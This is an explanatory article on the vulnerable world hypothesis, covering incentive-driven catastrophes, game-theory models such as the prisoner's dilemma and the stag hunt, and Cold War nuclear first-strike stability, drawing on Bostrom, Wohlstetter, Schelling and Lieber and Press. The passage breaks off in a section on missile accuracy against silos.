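# Vulnerable-world scenarios driven by the incentives of powerful states or of many weak actors

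## What the vulnerable world hypothesis says about incentives

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make civilisational devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which preventive policing and global governance are limited and people have a wide range of motives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the hypothesis in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and sorted the possible dangers into four types. In two of them, devastation can happen without anyone wanting it, because governments, companies or ordinary people benefit from doing the harmful thing or fear what will happen to them if they don't.

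### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and most balls drawn so far have been white. Grey balls are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

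Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's example of a narrow escape. When the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know that a bomb would require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any capable student could eventually have destroyed a city. Expert opinion was a poor guide to how dangerous the technology would be. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander with long experience of naval weapons, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off.

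Bostrom admits that the urn metaphor is crude. Inventors often have some idea of what they are about to find, as if the balls had different textures that gave a hint of their colour, and one discovery leads to others. He also suggests imagining a crowd of prospectors all reaching in at once "in hopes of gold and glory, and citations", rather than one careful person drawing the balls. This brings in incentives, because a prospector who holds back leaves the ball for someone else.

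### The claim and its threshold

The hypothesis has two conditions built into it. Devastation becomes extremely likely if technological development continues and if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. Bostrom defines that condition by three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes by individuals or small groups virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
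- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems or protecting global commons, least of all where states see vital security interests at stake.
- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely from self-interest (money, power, status, comfort, convenience), and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few "the apocalyptic residual".

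Bostrom defines civilisational devastation as any harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for longer than ten years. In a world of eight billion people, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom notes that the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population, and that world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. He set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. People who dislike surveillance or world government might accept a good deal of either to avoid a nuclear holocaust. The threshold is still high enough that a disaster that killed a hundred million people, which would be among the worst in history, would reach less than a tenth of the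 death toll in the definition.

The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, because a change in institutions or conditions, called stabilisation, can keep a vulnerability from ending in catastrophe. Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he thinks the evidence gives nobody good reason to be confident that it is false. Nielsen approves of leaving the question open and proposes a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that capabilities that make civilisation's end near-inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to arrive, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range with many positions between them. Other writers dispute the vulnerable world hypothesis, the proposed remedies or both.

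### Four types of vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation with it. Bostrom calls the standard example "easy nukes". The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be to use. A bomb that can destroy a city has to be easy to make before it threatens civilisation, but a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release need only be moderately easy to make.

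In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and, by default, have incentives to do so. The main example is a nuclear standoff in which whoever attacks first survives.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors who need not be powerful each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. This might happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is.

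Type-0 covers accidents, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and its discovery leads by default to unintended devastation. Bostrom adds that the disaster must come from bad luck, meaning that the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate perfectly. If they went ahead only because a rival might get there first, the case belongs under Type-2a, even if nobody wanted the result.

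### Why ordinary motives are enough

Type-1 depends on people with very unusual motives. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. That is more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion, and civilisation would not last if each of them could destroy a city. Bostrom guesses that halving the residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance how many such people it would take to cause devastation with a given technology, and the number could be anywhere from one to many thousands.

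Type-2 vulnerabilities, by contrast, arise when the harmful act appeals to normally motivated actors. The act therefore has to offer something most people or most states want: money, status, convenience, or relief from the fear of being attacked. An act that only one person in a million would choose cannot produce a Type-2b vulnerability, because each act does so little damage. Similarly, a handful of governments able to launch a devastating attack would be much less alarming if only one government in a million would do so in their position.

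To estimate how large the reward must be, Bostrom imagines a private act, open to almost everyone, that saves each person who does it a fraction X of annual income but destroys civilisation if half the world's population does it. Hardly anyone would bother if X were 0. He suspects that an X of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity, because most people give very little to global charity. This guess has thin support, as he partly concedes when he notes that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good. His next point does not depend on the exact figure. If a great moral improvement raised the X needed to tempt half of humanity from 1 to 2 per cent, it would save the world only in scenarios where the private gain was between 1 and 2 per cent.

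Type-2a scenarios involve fewer actors, sometimes only two, and a change of attitude could reduce the danger far more here. The danger from the same weapons depends on how the governments holding them regard each other. Bostrom remarks that a first-strike standoff would be much less frightening between countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

Ordinary motives make disaster easier to prevent in one way, because a person who acts for money will stop when the act is no longer profitable. A person who wants to destroy a city and does not mind dying will not stop for that reason. But the actors in a Type-2a case are mostly states, and no police force has authority over them.

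### Harm that falls on others

All the incentive cases rest on the idea of an externality, a harm or benefit of an act that falls on people other than the person who decides on it. Suppose each of ten people can do something that gains them 3 but causes a harm of 10, spread equally over all ten. The table shows the result when one of them acts.

| | Gain | Share of the harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
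| The person who acts | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| The other nine together | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| All ten together | 3 | −10 | −7 |

The group has a net loss of 7, but the person who decides has a net gain of 2. If all ten people reason the same way, each gains 3 and suffers 10 in harm, for a net loss of 7 each. As the group grows, the decider's share of the harm approaches zero.

Often the harm is uncertain, which makes it a risk externality. If the certain harm of 10 is replaced with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harm of 10,000, every figure in the table stays the same on average. But the decider collects the gain each time and usually sees nothing go wrong, so the past looks like evidence that the act is safe.

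Economists' standard answer, which Nielsen raises for dangerous technologies, is a Pigouvian tax, a charge on the act equal to the harm it does to others. In the example, the charge would be 9, so the person who acts would end up 7 behind instead of 2 ahead. Any charge above 2 would stop a purely selfish person. But someone must have the power to collect the charge, and nobody reliably has that power over sovereign states.

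### The prisoner's dilemma

When several actors impose externalities on one another, each actor's outcome depends on what the others do. Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, uses the term social dilemma for a situation in which the interests of the group and the individual conflict, and gives the prisoner's dilemma as the simplest such game. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other.

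Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain themselves or arm. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's, on a scale from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from arming. If B arms, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from arming. Whatever B does, A does better by arming, so in game theory terms arming (the uncooperative move, or "defection") strictly dominates restraint. B faces the same payoffs, so it arms too. Both get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had restrained themselves.

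Four payoffs define the game: the temptation T of defecting alone (4 here), the reward R for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment P for mutual defection (2) and the "sucker" payoff S for cooperating alone (1). Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides can end up arming even if neither misjudges the other. Even if A knew for certain that B would hold back, A would still get a higher payoff by arming.

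The ten people in the earlier example face a ten-player prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 2 by acting, however many others act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the best-known example, the tragedy of the commons, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. Herdsmen share a pasture. Each additional cow brings income only to its owner but wears down the grass for everyone, so every herdsman keeps adding cows until the pasture fails. A collective action problem is a situation like this, in which each actor's best choice leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would.

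### The assurance game

The problem is different if each state likes mutual restraint best and doesn't want to exploit the other. The payoffs 3 and 4 then switch places.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice is to match B, so the two states can settle on restraint and get 4 each, or get stuck arming and get 2 each. This is the assurance game, also called the stag hunt after a story of Rousseau's. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters who have lost sight of each other must each decide whether to keep after the stag, which neither can catch alone, or settle for a hare. Both prefer a share of the stag, but a hunter who keeps after it while the other goes for a hare gets nothing.

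Whether each state arms depends on how much it trusts the other, and the trust required can be calculated if the payoffs measure how much better one result is than another. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability p, restraint gives A an expected payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p), and arming gives 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is the better choice when p is above one half. In general, the threshold is (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)). If restraint against an armed opponent means destruction, so that S is, say, −5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to seven eighths. A state that is almost sure of its neighbour's good intentions may therefore still arm, because it could be destroyed if it is wrong.

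Robert Jervis's classic article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* uses the stag hunt to make this point about international politics. With no sovereign above them to make and enforce law, even states content with the status quo can end up worse off than they need to be. The security dilemma is that measures that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. According to the article's abstract, cooperation is more likely when being exploited does a state little harm, when exploiting others brings it little gain, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. The threshold formula likewise implies that a less harmful S or a smaller T lowers the confidence a state needs.

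### Why the remedies differ

In an assurance game, the actors already want the good outcome and lack only confidence in each other. Inspections, open communication and visible restraint can build that confidence, and once both sides hold back, neither has a reason to arm. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance alone does not help, because a state certain of its rival's restraint still does better by arming unless the payoffs change.

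In the example above, a penalty of 2 for arming would make restraint the better choice whatever the other state does. Arming would bring 2 instead of 4 against a restrained opponent, and 0 instead of 2 against an armed one. A narrower penalty could fall only on a state that arms while the other keeps its word. Arming against a restrained opponent would then bring 2 instead of 4, but mutual arming would still bring 2. This produces an assurance game, in which restraint is the best reply to restraint but each side again needs to trust the other. Many treaties could achieve this second result at best, and they would need inspection as well as punishment.

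Players who expect to meet again can cooperate without an outside enforcer, because each can punish a betrayal in the next round. This is consistent with Flood and Dresher's own test, in which two colleagues played the game a hundred times in a row and did not simply defect throughout. John Nash, whose equilibrium concept predicts mutual defection in a single round, replied that this was no evidence about a game played once. His objection matters a great deal for the worst Type-2a cases, because a devastating attack may leave no next round in which to punish anyone, whereas states can retaliate against each other over tariffs for decades.

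Confusing the two games is therefore a serious mistake, and an easy one, because in either game an observer may see two states arming as fast as they can. The games differ only in the states' preferences, specifically in whether each would hold back if it were sure that the other would.

### Four questions for every case

Payoffs are rarely specified in real cases, but an analyst can learn most of what matters by asking who gains from the harmful act, who bears the harm, whether others can see the act, and whether one actor's restraint achieves anything alone.

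A remedy has to outweigh what the actor expects to gain from the harmful action. If the gain is a saving of 1 per cent of income, a modest charge or a slightly cheaper substitute should be enough. Neither will sway a government that believes the action will save it from annihilation. The actor may also overestimate the gain, in which case better information might remove the incentive.

The more of the harm a decider bears, the more self-interest discourages the act. In the table of ten people, the person who acted bore a tenth of the damage. Had that person borne half, they would have lost 5 to gain 3, and no rule against the act would have been necessary.

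Visibility matters because people cannot punish, reward or respond to an act they do not detect. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, lists the ability to tell cooperation from defection as one factor that affects whether states cooperate. How much detection is needed depends on the type of vulnerability. For Type-1, the police might have to stop every attempt. Bostrom thinks many Type-2b problems require far less, because the damage builds up slowly, authorities can hold people to account afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape. Even a fully visible Type-2a act can be beyond remedy if others see it only once it is under way.

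Asking whether restraint by one actor helps separates problems that a conscientious actor can reduce from those that need an agreement. Bostrom thinks one actor's decision to be more careful may not help much with a Type-2a vulnerability and does basically nothing for Type-2b. But the details can change the answer. In the game of ten people, each act of restraint spares the others 9 while the person who abstains loses 2, so restraint helps the others but the abstainer has no selfish reason to choose it. If harm begins only past a threshold, as when an election is decided by a fixed number of votes, a single contribution makes no difference unless the total is already close. And if a less careful rival would replace whoever stops, restraint may change only who does the damage.

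## Nuclear first strike in the Cold War

A nuclear first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. It is Bostrom's main example of a Type-2a vulnerability, because a government that would rather have peace may still launch one if it thinks the enemy is about to. In the Cold War, the strength of this motive depended largely on whether each side had a second-strike capability, forces that could survive a first strike and inflict unacceptable damage in return.

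### From monopoly to vulnerable bombers

Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. During those four years it could have attacked without risking nuclear retaliation, but there was no Soviet bomb to pre-empt. After the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed, the two countries built up arsenals that, according to Bostrom, peaked at 70,000 warheads in 1986.

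In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that only the ability to strike back after an attack deters an enemy, not the ability to strike first. Many observers had assumed that neither side would dare to use the bomb once both had it. But one old bomb dropped from an obsolete plane might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground, so a count of each side's weapons reveals little about its ability to strike back.

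The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that if the ten planes stood at separate sites in extremely strong shelters, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving an attack of that size. According to congressional hearings in 1956, American bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time, including flights without bombs, though many people believed that a third of them were always in the air and ready to fight.

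Spreading the bombers over more airfields gave them only limited protection. A squadron cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile that could destroy it on the ground cost perhaps 16 million. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated that the cost ratio favoured the attacker by at least ten to one. Overseas bases brought medium-range bombers closer to their targets, but the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield against those bases as at intercontinental range, and with less warning.

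In Wohlstetter's account, a retaliatory force must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy the target despite any shelters. No planned weapon was good at all six. Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, would be hard for an enemy to find, but commanders would have trouble getting orders to it, and its small payload and low accuracy would do little against strong shelters.

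Soviet leaders also did not have to be reckless to attack. Their country had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War, and they might one day expect to lose far fewer people in a war they started. If they also feared an American attack, or a revolt spreading from their satellite states, striking first could be "the smaller risk". Wohlstetter was describing forces that the Soviet Union might have in the 1960s, and he called such matters "wildly uncertain", so his essay is better evidence of how a bomber force could fail than of how close a Soviet attack was.

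RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* recommended adding hardened missiles faster than planned and, in an emergency, spreading the concentrated B-47 bombers across more domestic airfields and putting B-52s in the air.

### Submarines, silos and mobile launchers

Nuclear strategists widely believe that the nuclear balance became stable once both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, by the mid-1960s. Before then, Bostrom notes, American war plans put much more emphasis on striking the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis. Missile submarines were particularly useful for securing the ability to retaliate, since most experts thought that no attacker could destroy a whole fleet in a first strike. For a time the United States also kept some long-range bombers in the air around the clock, but this was very costly and raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorised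 attack.

A state with enough hardened silos, which are underground launchers built to withstand all but a close hit, can expect some of its missiles to survive any attack. But it can use the same missiles for a counterforce attack, one aimed at the opponent's weapons rather than its cities. Suppose one side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, the other has 200, and two warheads reliably destroy one silo. The larger side can eliminate the smaller force with 400 missiles and keep 600 in reserve. If the smaller side fires everything, it destroys 100 silos and then faces 900 missiles. The larger side may have wanted only to make sure that some of its missiles would survive, but its rival now has a reason to build more missiles or to fire early.

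Equal numbers of missiles do not solve the problem if each missile carries several warheads, as many did from the 1970s. The table assumes that each side has 1,000 silos and that an attacker again aims two warheads at each silo.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Silos destroyed | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
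| 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up its whole force and still leaves its victim with 500 missiles. An attacker with ten warheads per missile destroys all of its victim's missiles using only a fifth of its own. The low accuracy of Polaris was an advantage here, because a missile that can reliably hit only a city cannot disarm the enemy.

Launchers that move by road are harder to attack than silos because the attacker does not know where to aim. The Soviet Union deployed them in 1985, and Bostrom credits them with "some stabilization" in the last years of the Cold War.

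Each superpower put missiles to sea for its own protection, without needing a world authority to make it do so. This also benefited the other side, because a state whose missiles are safe can wait in a crisis instead of striking first. Large silo forces, by contrast, made the rival less safe.

### When striking beats waiting

A small model shows how these weapons changed the incentive. Let S be the cost to a state of suffering a first strike, and F the cost of striking first, which comes mostly from retaliation. Let p be the probability that the other side will attack. If nobody attacks, the cost is zero. Waiting has an expected cost of pS and striking costs F, so striking is better when

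p > F/S

Suppose a government would lose 100 if the enemy struck first (S). If the enemy's submarines would survive and retaliate, the government might lose 90 by striking first (F), and it should wait unless it is more than 90 per cent sure of being attacked. If a first strike would destroy nearly all the enemy's weapons, F might be 5, and the threshold falls to 5 per cent. A government that sees a 10 per cent chance of attack expects to lose 10 by waiting. Striking first would raise that expected loss to 90 in the first case but halve it to 5 in the second. Crisis stability, the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first, is high when F is close to S.

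In the model, a side that decides to strike always strikes first. If both sides might fire at the same time and each would then lose M, the threshold becomes F / (F + S − M). With F = 5, S = 100 and M = 50, the threshold rises from about 0.05 to about 0.09.

In the model, waiting also brings no loss if no attack comes. But Wohlstetter imagined Soviet leaders facing defeat in a regional war or a revolt among their satellites, who would lose something by waiting. If that loss is 50 and a first strike would avert it, the threshold for F = 90 falls from 0.90 to 0.80. A real government also has options besides striking and waiting, such as negotiating, making a concession, or preparing to launch when its radar shows incoming missiles.

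The ratio F/S also omits the effect on smaller wars. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons dramatically lowers the probability of conventional war. Plausibly, leaders are more careful about starting a border war that could easily turn nuclear. A low threshold would then make crises rarer but each one more dangerous, and F/S does not show which effect is larger.

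F and S count only the rivals' own losses and leave out externalities such as fallout, famine and economic collapse in other countries. Outsiders may also act. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) considers an agent that has found a known aggressor but cannot be sure who else is nearby. In one example, striking is best if no unseen party intervenes. For striking to remain best whatever the agent believes unseen parties might do, the chance that one of them acts must be at most 0.445 over a short horizon, or 0.039 over two hundred steps. This worst-case standard suits contact between distant civilisations, the paper's main example, better than the Cold War, when the superpowers knew who the other nuclear states were.

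### How a gain from attack changes the game

So far, attacking has brought only losses. The next table shows the results for A and then B when F is 5, M is 50 and S is 100.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −100, −5 |
| A strikes | −5, −100 | −50, −50 |

If B waits, A loses nothing by waiting and 5 by striking. If B strikes, A loses 100 by waiting and 50 by striking. A's best choice is to match B, so this is an assurance game.

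Now suppose that a successful surprise attack also brings territory or resources worth 10. Each −5 in the table becomes 5. Striking is now better for A whether B waits (5 against 0) or strikes (−50 against −100). The same is true for B, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes when the gain exceeds F. A gain of 3, for example, would still leave the attacker 2 worse off than under peace. A secure second-strike capability therefore guards against greed as well as fear, because it raises the gain an attacker would need.

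### Schelling's reciprocal fear

The basic model takes p as given, although p depends on what the other side fears. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether fears about each other's fears could drive two rational players to attack. His example is a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence. Schelling included the analysis in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960).

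Schelling assigns peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack h, simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −h. Each player also has a known probability P of attacking when he should not, whether through irrationality, accident or a preference for war not reflected in the payoffs. Against such an opponent, waiting is worth (1 − P) − Ph and attacking is worth (1 − P)h, so waiting is better when P < 1 − h.

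With h at 0.5, the limit for P is also 0.5. If each player has a 0.2 chance of attacking irrationally, both choose to wait, and each player's chance of attacking stays at 0.2. Fear of the other's fear doesn't raise the risk, because each can see that neither has enough reason to pre-empt. If one player's P rises even slightly above 0.5, the other attacks in self-defence, the first player foresees this, and both attack for certain. In this version, the risk either stays at its starting level or jumps to certainty, without a gradual spiral.

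Over a long confrontation, a small risk of irrational attack can add up until it exceeds the limit. In Schelling's version of the game where the players take turns, a 1 per cent chance per turn, for example, adds up to more than one half by the opponent's 69th turn. If the players expect the game to last that long, whoever moves first attacks at once.

Fear of attack can spiral when each side relies on an imperfect warning system. A commander who demands less evidence before firing is less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber. A government that grows more afraid will therefore tend to accept weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and may lower its own standard of evidence. Depending on how strongly each side reacts, the danger either settles at a higher level or keeps growing. Both sides would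 be better off with less sensitive systems, but neither can easily check what evidence the other would demand in an emergency, so a violation of any agreement might go undetected until it led to war.

Schelling proposes reducing the advantage of a surprise attack. If two gunfighters were each sure to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first. He argues that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of survival. He also suggests that a rich state might pay to improve its enemy's warning system, much as a distrustful business partner might buy the other a padlock for their shared vault.

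The same remedy can work when victory is worth more than peace (h > 1). If a surprise attack succeeds with probability Q, waiting is better when P < 1 − Qh. When h is 1.5 and Q is 1, waiting is never better, whatever the value of P. If Q falls to 0.4, both players can wait as long as P is below 0.4.

### Why a first-strike advantage may not be enough

Schelling's limit depends on the reward for surprise and the chance that the other side attacks. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, argues that strategists had focused too narrowly on the reward for surprise. He accepts that a pre-emptive attack may seem the least bad option even when terrible retaliation is certain, if going first brings some advantage and war seems likely enough. But he also analyses games that remain completely stable despite a first-strike advantage, and identifies four general conditions that together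 ensure this stability.

The basic model illustrates his point. With F at 5 and S at 100, the advantage of striking first is very large, but if each side is certain that the other will wait, p is zero and neither attacks. The advantage matters only once something raises p, such as an accident, a false alarm, or doubt about what the other side wants.

### When motives are uncertain

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two rival governments, each of which knows how eager it is to arm but not how eager the other is. Almost every possible government would prefer that neither side arm, but a tiny fraction would arm whatever the other did.

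Suppose this aggressive fraction is 1 per cent, and another 2 per cent would arm if they saw at least a 1 per cent chance that the rival will. Now 3 per cent of governments would arm, which may prompt those that would arm at a 3 per cent risk to do so, and so on until all of them arm. Baliga and Sjöström show that, if governments' payoffs are uncertain enough, an arms race is the only equilibrium, even when the aggressive fraction is close to zero. The process stops if some step adds no more governments, as would happen if every government outside the aggressive 1 per cent needed at least a 20 per cent risk before it armed.

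Unenforceable promises can prevent this arms race, even though every government has a reason to sound peaceful because it wants its rival to stay unarmed. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, the toughest governments and the most peaceful ones both send a conciliatory message. Governments in between, which mainly want to do whatever the rival does, send an aggressive message. This makes the rival more likely to arm but removes the uncertainty about what it will do. The messages therefore convey information, and if aggressive governments are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero.

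Baliga and Sjöström warn that their result, which comes from a model of buying weapons, may not extend to starting wars. A large first-strike advantage makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely, where talk does not help. Talk also cannot solve Schelling's problem if the danger comes from a faulty warning system. Talks could therefore have helped the superpowers in the decades when they were choosing what to build, but been of little use in a crisis between two vulnerable forces.

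Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel study another kind of uncertainty in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2010), in which the two sides assess their common situation slightly differently, so neither can be sure how the other sees it. If both know the payoffs exactly, weapons always deter. Under this strategic risk, however, larger arsenals can make peace harder to sustain over some range, because they increase the losses from being attacked while waiting as well as the losses from attacking.

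A standard result for simple games of this kind is that, when the differences in assessment are very small, each side does what would be best against an opponent equally likely to strike or wait. In the earlier table without the gain of 10, the average loss against such an opponent is 50 from waiting and 27.5 from striking, so both sides strike although both prefer peace. If F were 90 and M were 95, the average loss would still be 50 from waiting but 92.5 from striking, so both would wait. In this setting, fear leads to attack when the threshold for p is below one half.

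### Bostrom's "safe first strike"

Bostrom asks how the Cold War might have gone if a few technical differences had made a nuclear first strike much more likely to succeed. In his counterfactual, as in reality, only large, advanced states can build nuclear weapons.

He first imagines a technology that makes missile submarines easy to track. The forces that were hardest to destroy then become as vulnerable as any others. In the basic model, this lowers F for the attacker unless the victim can rely on silos, bombers or mobile launchers instead.

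Next, he supposes that nuclear weapons are more fragile, so that one explosion destroys other weapons over a much wider radius. The area affected grows with the square of the radius, so tripling the radius multiplies the area by nine. Attackers would need fewer warheads, and defenders would have to spread their weapons much further apart.

A state with vulnerable missiles might still deter an attack if it could launch them before the enemy's warheads arrived, although relying on a quick launch would expose it to the false-alarm problem that Schelling described. Bostrom's third change removes this option by making missile launches very hard to detect.

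Whichever side struck first would now survive relatively unscathed, or might at least believe it would. That belief could be wrong, since Bostrom notes that war planners at the time largely ignored nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, and that even a successful attacker would suffer from fallout and a worldwide depression. But a government decides based on the F it expects, so a mistaken belief in safety creates the same incentive as real safety.

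Bostrom's last change gives the attacker an economic motive. In reality, he argues, the main attraction of a first strike is relief from the fear of suffering one. New manufacturing or energy technology could make physical resources more valuable, and population growth could do the same for farmland, making conquest profitable again. Some scholars believe conquest has become much less profitable in post-industrial economies and this has contributed to peace, though he also cites a dissenting view. The first three changes lower F and make fear more dangerous, but the economic gain could turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

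The counterfactual does not necessarily meet Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation, which is the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population or a drop of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. In 1985 the United States had about 5 per cent of the world's population and the Soviet Union about 6 per cent, so the complete destruction of either would have fallen well short of the population criterion. To meet the threshold, the war would have to spread to allied countries, cause famine through nuclear winter, or reduce world GDP by the required amount. All of these are conceivable in a large nuclear war, but they would be less certain the more cleanly a first strike disarmed its victim.

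### How close the Cold War came

Since the Cold War ended, opened archives and the testimony of former officials have revealed many dangerous practices and incidents. Scholars disagree about how much luck it took to survive them. Bostrom cites an estimate by Carl Lundgren (2013), based on a set of near misses, that the superpowers had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. The international security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability of nuclear war was always very low.

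The absence of nuclear war does little to settle the dispute. An annual risk of 1.6 per cent between 1949 and 1991 would have given about an even chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 42 years, while an annual risk of 0.1 per cent would have given about a 96 per cent chance. The absence of war therefore favours the lower estimate by slightly less than two to one, which modestly supports Waltz and Mueller.

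Near misses provide more information, but turning them into a probability requires judging how likely each one was to end in war, which nobody can observe directly. Kennedy had inside knowledge of only the American side of the Cuban crisis, and his odds were a personal judgement. The disagreement is also about nuclear war by any route, so a high overall risk could have come mainly from accidents and false alarms, even if neither government ever had a strong incentive for a deliberate first strike.

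A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, whom Bostrom quotes, said that for a period the United States could identify individual Soviet submarines and "know exactly where they were", in port or at sea. He felt comfortable that it could seriously damage the Soviet missile submarine force at very short notice. If he was right, the United States partly met one condition of the "safe first strike" counterfactual at a time when most strategists thought that practically impossible. That condition may be returning if new sensors are making nuclear forces easier to find.

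The admiral's claim is far from proof that a first strike would have been safe, because it is one officer's recollection and describes serious damage rather than total destruction. The Soviet Union also had land-based missiles, and even a few that survived could have destroyed American cities. The effect on Soviet incentives would have depended on what Soviet leaders knew. They could wait in a crisis if they believed their submarines were hidden, but discovering mid-crisis that the Americans were following the whole fleet would have given them a reason to fire their land-based missiles before losing those too.

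## Whether nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy

For much of the Cold War, silos, submarines and mobile launchers made a disarming first strike very hard to achieve. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that advances in computing are making such a strike easier.

States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them (in silos, for example), by concealing them on land or under the sea, and by building more than they need. Lieber and Press point out that hardening and concealment tend to be incompatible, because a silo is difficult to build in secret and a mobile launcher is easy to destroy once someone finds it. Spare weapons help either way, but the world's stockpiles shrank by about 80 per cent between the end of the Cold War and 2017, which left an attacker fewer targets.

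Kenneth Waltz held that thwarting a first strike is easy and cheap, so a state with a survivable arsenal can drop out of the arms race. On that view, the superpowers were wrong to keep racing. Lieber and Press think it made sense to continue, because a rival's new technology can make weapons that were once safe vulnerable to attack.

### Accurate missiles against silos

Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable, the distance from the target within which half its warheads should land. Better guidance reportedly cut this from 183 to 120 metres for the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile. Lieber and Press used such figures in standard formulas to calculate the chance that one warhead would destroy a silo able to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, about 200 times atmospheric pressure. For land-based missiles, the chance rose from 54 per cent in 1985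 to 74 per cent in 2017. For submarine missiles, it rose from 9 to 80 per cent with the larger of the two current warheads. Submarines, which could once threaten only cities and other soft targets, can now help to disarm an enemy.

An attacker can aim several warheads at each silo, but the warheads may destroy one another, a problem called fratricide. They have to arrive at least three to five seconds apart to escape each other's blast. Six to eight seconds after the first explosion, the debris cools into a dust cloud that can destroy incoming warheads and takes about 20 minutes to settle. For decades this left time for only about two warheads per silo. Better accuracy eases the problem by reducing near misses, the only failures that usually leave an intact silo under a dust cloud. A missile that breaks down usually causes no explosion near the target, so there is no dust to block another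 warhead.

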